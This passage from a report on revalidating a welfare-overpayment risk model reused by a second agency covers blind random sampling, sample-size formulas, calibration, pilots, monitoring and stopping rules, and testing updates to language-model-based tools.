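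| Fresh test after any correction | The corrected model's hit rate | The same mark, on cases nobody used for the correction | Retrain once, then reject |
| Limited live pilot | Results with staff involved, for each group | The hit rate holds and gaps between groups stay within a preset limit | Stop, find the cause and repeat the blind sample |
| Monitoring | The hit rate over time | Each quarter's random sample stays above the stopping count | Pause the model and use the fallback process |

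### Comparing the agencies on paper

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a ready-made list of questions, in the form of 27 items that a medical paper on a prediction model should report. They include how and when researchers assessed the outcome, whether the assessors were blinded, how researchers measured each input, how much data was missing and why the sample was large enough. The paper should also report any differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.

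The checklist covers what to report but doesn't set a standard for what is acceptable. Agency B can still send the items to Agency A as questions, and a blank answer is informative. Rotterdam, for example, couldn't have explained the language code of 0 in about half its records.

Agency B should compare what happens to a flagged person at each agency, the law each applies, how each defines the outcome and which data fields each uses. The comparison of outcome definitions should include the period over which each agency measures income, since a mismatch there alone caused errors in thousands of cases in Michigan. Agency B should also check when staff fill in each data field, because a field completed during an investigation can't help choose whom to investigate.

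An agency can sometimes reuse a model despite a difference between the two agencies. Suppose only Agency B counts an adult child's earnings. If 3% of its recipients live with a working adult child, it can leave those households out and test the model on everyone else. If 40% do, it should expect to retrain the model.

### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the agency scores live cases but nobody sees or acts on the scores. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that health care has no formal guidelines for silent runs, and Adelaide University's announcement of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), describes huge variation in how hospitals conduct them. An agency will therefore have to write its own list of checks.

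*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart-rhythm drugs, is a useful starting point. The checks it lists for a silent phase include missing data, delays, changes in the mix of patients and how often the model can't properly assess a patient. For Agency B, that means comparing how often each field is empty at the two agencies and counting the recipients who resemble nobody in Agency A's data. Agency B should also score the same files twice, a check that Nissewaard's program failed.

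There is no single right flag rate, and the practical limit is staff time. Nissewaard's reviews took three hours per file. At that pace, reviewing 1,120 flags a year would take 3,360 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

A silent run doesn't show whether the flags are right. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) notes that accuracy, and any fairness measure based on errors, often can't be estimated without outcomes. Even hospitals sometimes lack a firm outcome. *The silent trial*, which concerns a tool for reading kidney ultrasounds, counted a case as positive if the child had surgery, which the researchers concede depends partly on the surgeon's judgement.

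An agency that already reviews every recipient on a regular cycle can collect outcomes with almost no extra work, as Nissewaard could have. Other agencies have to choose cases to investigate to get them.

### Investigating a blind random sample

Agency B draws random samples of flagged and unflagged cases, shuffles them into one list and gives every case the same checks. Investigators don't see the scores or know which cases the model flagged. If they knew, they might look harder at flagged people and find more as a result. British councils, for example, can give high-risk claims fuller checks.

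A second reviewer should decide part of the sample independently. The CSG Justice Center asks for 80% agreement between assessors, but that threshold is too easy to meet when the outcome is rare. Two reviewers who each confirmed 6% of cases at random would agree on 89% of them. The Center's guidelines also accept kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and call values from 0.60 to 0.74 good. If kappa is below 0.60, Agency B should fix its review process before using the reviewers' decisions to judge any model.

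The first 50 flagged cases will probably show which explanation of the flag count is closer to the truth. Under covariate shift, staff would confirm about 22 of them, with a 95% chance of a number between 15 and 29. Under label shift, they would confirm about 6, usually between 2 and 11. A count from 12 to 14 fits neither explanation well and would suggest that something else differs between the agencies.

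Whether the model passes is a slightly different question, because the mark is 23%:

- With 18 or more confirmed, the hit rate is clearly above break-even, and the model passes.
- With 5 or fewer, it is clearly below, and the model fails.
- With anything in between, the agency should keep going.

If the shift is a covariate shift, 50 cases are enough for the model to pass about nine times in ten. If it is a label shift, the expected six cases fall just short of a clear failure, but testing another 50 would normally settle the result.

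### How many cases each guarantee needs

Publishing an actual hit rate takes more cases than deciding whether to use the model. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for this, and suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, or 5 points either way. That corresponds to a standard error (SE) of 0.05/1.96, about 0.0255. With *h* for the hit rate, *r* for recall and *b* for the base rate, Agency B needs

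$$n_{\text{flagged}}=\frac{h(1-h)}{SE^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{random}}=\frac{r(1-r)}{SE^2\,b}$$

For a hit rate of 43.75%, the first formula gives a sample of 0.246/0.00065, or about 378 flagged cases. If the agency cared only about its present 1,120 flags, about 283 would be enough, because they would be a large share of those flags, but it presumably also wants to know about next year's. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) allows pilot data in the final sample, so the first 50 cases can count towards the 378.

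The second formula gives the number of randomly chosen recipients needed to estimate recall. It has the base rate in the denominator because only overpaid recipients count toward recall, and a random sample contains few of them.

| Guarantee | Whom to investigate | Number under covariate shift | Number under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reading is closer | Flagged people | 50 | 50 |
| Hit rate within 5 points | Flagged people | 378 | 168 |
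| Recall within about 9 or 10 points (100 overpaid people) | Random recipients | 1,240 | 5,000 |
| Recall within 5 points | Random recipients | 4,540 | 16,100 |

If 2% of recipients are overpaid, finding 100 of them takes 5,000 investigations chosen at random, which would cover half of Agency B's recipients. Sampling flagged and unflagged people separately would save fewer than 500 of those investigations, even with the best split between the two groups, because the overpaid people the model misses are so rare.

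A smaller sample can still put an upper bound on how many overpayments the model misses. If the label shift assumption holds and Agency B investigates 400 unflagged people, it would expect to find about three overpayments. Three in 400 is compatible with 14 to 193 overpaid people among all 8,880 unflagged recipients. If the model catches 140, its recall could be between 42% and 91%. That range is too wide to advertise as a recall figure, but it does rule out a model that misses far more than half of the overpayments. An agency that can't afford a larger sample should publish the range and make no firmer claim about recall.

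Checking calibration is at least as demanding. Riley, Debray and colleagues calculate that a proper test of a model predicting heart-valve failure, which affects 1.8% of patients, needs 9,835 people, of whom 177 would have the outcome. Agency B's base rate under label shift is nearly the same. The CSG Justice Center suggests a sample of 500, which would include about ten overpayments. A sample that size could show only that the model's predicted total is right to within a factor of about 1.8.

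Small calibration tests can give convincing but wrong results. Riley, Snell and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, and made the model's predictions correct by design. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

An older rule of thumb, from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, is to include at least 100 cases with the outcome and ideally 200. Riley, Snell and colleagues accept this as a starting point but prefer a calculation for each model. For the COVID-19 model, their calculation requires 408 cases with the outcome among 949 patients.

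Fewer cases may be enough if the agency only has to make a decision. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) compares sample sizes for a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse. Calculations based on the value of better decisions gave considerably smaller sample sizes than calculations based on precise calibration. Similarly, Agency B can tell that its hit rate is above 23% without knowing whether it is 40% or 47%.

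### Correcting the model and testing it again

Suppose label shift has occurred and the model fails with a hit rate of 12.5%. Agency B should next check whether overpayments are still more common at higher scores. If they are, the model still ranks people usefully, and a new threshold may be enough.

In the earlier example, Agency A split its flags into high and medium scores. Under label shift, 276 of Agency B's recipients score high, of whom 80 (29%) are overpaid, and 844 score medium, of whom 60 (7%) are overpaid. If Agency B reviews only the high scorers, its hit rate rises above break-even and its yearly result goes from a loss of 154 to a gain of 21 (80 − 0.3 × 196), but its recall drops from 70% to 40%.

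The margin is so thin that confirming the true rate is above 23% would take about 230 reviews of high scorers, most of a year's supply. An agency could reasonably decide that a gain of 21 overpayments doesn't justify the effort.

If the agency uses the predicted risks themselves, for instance to decide how thorough a review should be, it has to recalibrate them too. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor may be enough under label shift, but recalibrating OxRec in Tajikistan required a second number to shrink the differences between people's predicted risks.

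If overpayments don't become more common as scores rise, neither fix can help, and the agency has to retrain the model or reject it. *From bedside to bench* suggests building a version for the local population as one remedy. This takes far more outcomes than setting a threshold. The census experiments show that 32 local cases can sometimes improve a model, but that is too few to certify one.

Any correction needs a test on new cases, such as those from a later month. A threshold that staff chose because it worked well on one sample will usually look better on that sample than on the next. Amsterdam's bias correction balanced the groups in old cases but not in the live pilot.

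Each further attempt also raises the chance that a model passes by luck. A model with a true hit rate exactly at break-even has about a 3% chance of passing by getting 18 or more of 50 cases right. If the agency tests five such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 13%. One retraining is a sensible limit before the agency drops the model.

### A limited live pilot

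A pilot tests both the model and what staff do with its flags, whereas the blind sample tests only the model. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says a tool should enter a pilot only after it has met its success criteria, with explicit human approval of its outputs and a fallback the hospital has already tested. A benefit agency should also require that no payment stop because of a flag alone. California's wrong flags did so much damage because the state stopped payments before checking them.

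Agency B could randomly assign half of its new cases to the model and leave the rest to the existing process. This would give it the comparison that Amsterdam may have lacked. The model passes if it finds more overpayments per 100 reviews than the existing process and its hit rate is close to the rate in the blind sample. If blind reviewers confirmed 44% of flags but pilot staff who can see the flags confirm 55%, the extra 11 points may arise because the flags influence staff. Agency B could avoid this by hiding the flags from staff, as DWP does.

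The agency must also choose a fairness measure and a limit before the pilot starts. The number of people flagged will limit how precisely it can measure fairness. With hit rates near 44%, it needs about 189 flagged people in each group to measure a gap in hit rates to within 10 points. A six-month pilot on half the caseload would produce about 280 flags. Even if these were split equally between two groups, the margin would be about 12 points, so the pilot would reliably detect only large gaps.

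If a group has only ten flags, the agency cannot yet tell how well the model works for that group. The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes confidence intervals for important subgroups, and publishing them will make this uncertainty clear. The agency can then keep collecting results for small groups after the pilot.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

This area has the least published evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds many calls for monitoring and for plans to retire models, but little evidence of how organisations do either.

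If Agency B's hit rate turned out to be about 44%, a suitable rule would be to review 50 randomly chosen flagged cases blind each quarter and pause the model if staff confirm 12 or fewer. While the hit rate stays the same, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% each quarter, or about 6% over five years. If the rate drops to 12.5%, the first quarterly review after the drop will almost certainly trigger a pause. If it drops only to the break-even rate of 23%, the chance of a pause is nearly two in three each quarter.

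The agency should also keep sampling unflagged people, or it will gradually lose track of those the model misses. Sampling 25 a quarter gives 100 a year. Under covariate shift, three or four of those 100 would normally be overpaid, so finding ten would be a warning.

Events such as a change in the benefit rules, a new application form, a new data supplier or a reorganisation of the review team call for a new test without waiting for the count. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* similarly recommends that courts and prisons retest at short intervals if their practices and populations change often.

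Ploddi and colleagues point out that an effective model can improve outcomes and thereby reduce its own measured performance, so a falling hit rate doesn't prove that the model has got worse. If recipients start reporting income on time because they expect to be checked, a smaller share of flags will be correct. Pausing is still the correct response to a hit rate below break-even, because the reviews no longer pay for themselves, but the agency needn't conclude that adopting the model was a mistake.

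The fallback process needs testing too. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose own errors were uneven between groups. Whoever has the authority to pause the model should know in advance what will replace it.

### Tools built on language models

If Agency B copies a prompt that tells a language model to pick out suspicious files, the same stages apply, but the agency has to keep more things fixed. It should record the model version, the full instructions, any documents the tool can look up and the settings that control randomness. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering revalidation after a change to any of the main components, including prompts and knowledge sources. Rewriting even one sentence of the prompt may change the tool enough to require revalidation.

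It also needs local test documents. The files from the blind sample are ideal because staff have already established their outcomes. They also contain the agency's own abbreviations, scanned letters and half-finished notes, which a supplier's demonstration probably won't include. The agency should keep these files from the supplier and from whoever writes the prompt. If someone adjusts the prompt until the model gets them right, the files can no longer show how well it handles documents it wasn't tuned on.

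*AI is already in the theatre of war* describes a test of PEACH, a hospital chatbot, on 240 real cases. Doctors first made their own decisions, then compared the chatbot's answers with guidelines and expert opinion. Accuracy was high, but the team updated the chatbot whenever it found a deficiency, so the 240 cases didn't all test the same version. An agency revalidating a reused model can fix problems during testing, but should then freeze the model and run a final test on new cases.

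When the vendor updates the model, the agency can run the new version on the stored files and compare its answers with the old version's. Only the files on which the versions disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 20 files, and the old version was right on 15 of them and the new one on 5. If the two versions were equally accurate, the new one would do this badly or worse only about 2% of the time, so the agency should refuse the update or investigate further.

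Testing the new version on stored files costs almost nothing, but the old version flagged most of the investigated files with overpayments. If the new version flags a different kind of person, the agency will have few stored files to show whether it is right, and will have to investigate some of the newly flagged cases.

Unannounced vendor updates are harder to handle. Agency B should ask for a contract that provides a fixed version and advance notice of updates. If it gets neither, it can rerun the stored files every week and treat any unexplained change in the answers as an update. If the answers keep changing between tests, the tool has no stable hit rate to certify.

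### Cost, burden and delay

The extra work of revalidation is mainly in the unflagged sample, which would take 1,200 hours for 400 people at three hours each. A first sample of 50 flagged cases takes 150 hours, but the agency would have reviewed flagged people anyway. Small agencies may object that they lack the resources for this, but skipping the tests could take more time. Under label shift, using the model untested would produce 980 needless reviews a year, or 2,940 hours.

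An agency the size of Nissewaard, with ten investigations a quarter, would need more than a year to investigate even 50 flagged cases. It could share a test with neighbours that have the same rules and reviewers. Riley, Snell and colleagues suggest combining data from several sources. The agency can also use any random audit it already carries out for its accounts, if someone scores those cases.

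The size of the test can also depend on what is at stake. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues for matching validation to the scope and consequences of a tool's use instead of setting one minimum for everybody. Testing on 50 cases, with a hit rate known to within 14 points, may be enough for a flag that only prompts a staff member to reread a file, but not for one that sends someone to a claimant's home. An agency that can't carry out the test its intended use requires can choose a lower-stakes use or do without the model.

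The burden on innocent people is a more serious objection. Nearly all of the 400 unflagged people would have done nothing wrong (about 397 under label shift), and being investigated can be frightening. The agency can reduce the harm by starting with records it already holds, telling people it picked them at random, continuing all payments and ruling out home visits. It must treat flagged people in the sample the same way, or the two groups' results won't be comparable. Lighter checks will miss some overpayments, so the measured hit rate will be somewhat too low.

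If the agency skips the sample, the burden still falls on innocent people the model wrongly flags. There would be 980 of them a year under label shift, and they may come mostly from a few groups. A random sample at least spreads the burden evenly, and the agency can stop once it has its answer. But Agency B shouldn't investigate 5,000 people to measure recall, because that would disturb half the caseload for one number. People who reject risk profiling in welfare altogether will see the burden as one more reason not to use the model.

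Delay also costs money if the model works. With *w* = 0.3, a year's use is worth 301 under covariate shift and −154 under label shift. If officials think the two equally likely, using the model immediately is worth 73.5 on average over the first year. If they first test for a month and then use the model only if it passes, the average is about 138 (half of 301 × 11/12), assuming the test result is correct. With a six-month test, the average would be about 75, roughly the same as with immediate use.

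If the agency is already 90% sure of covariate shift, the longest worthwhile delay in that year is about three weeks. Five reviewers could still check the first 50 cases in one week.
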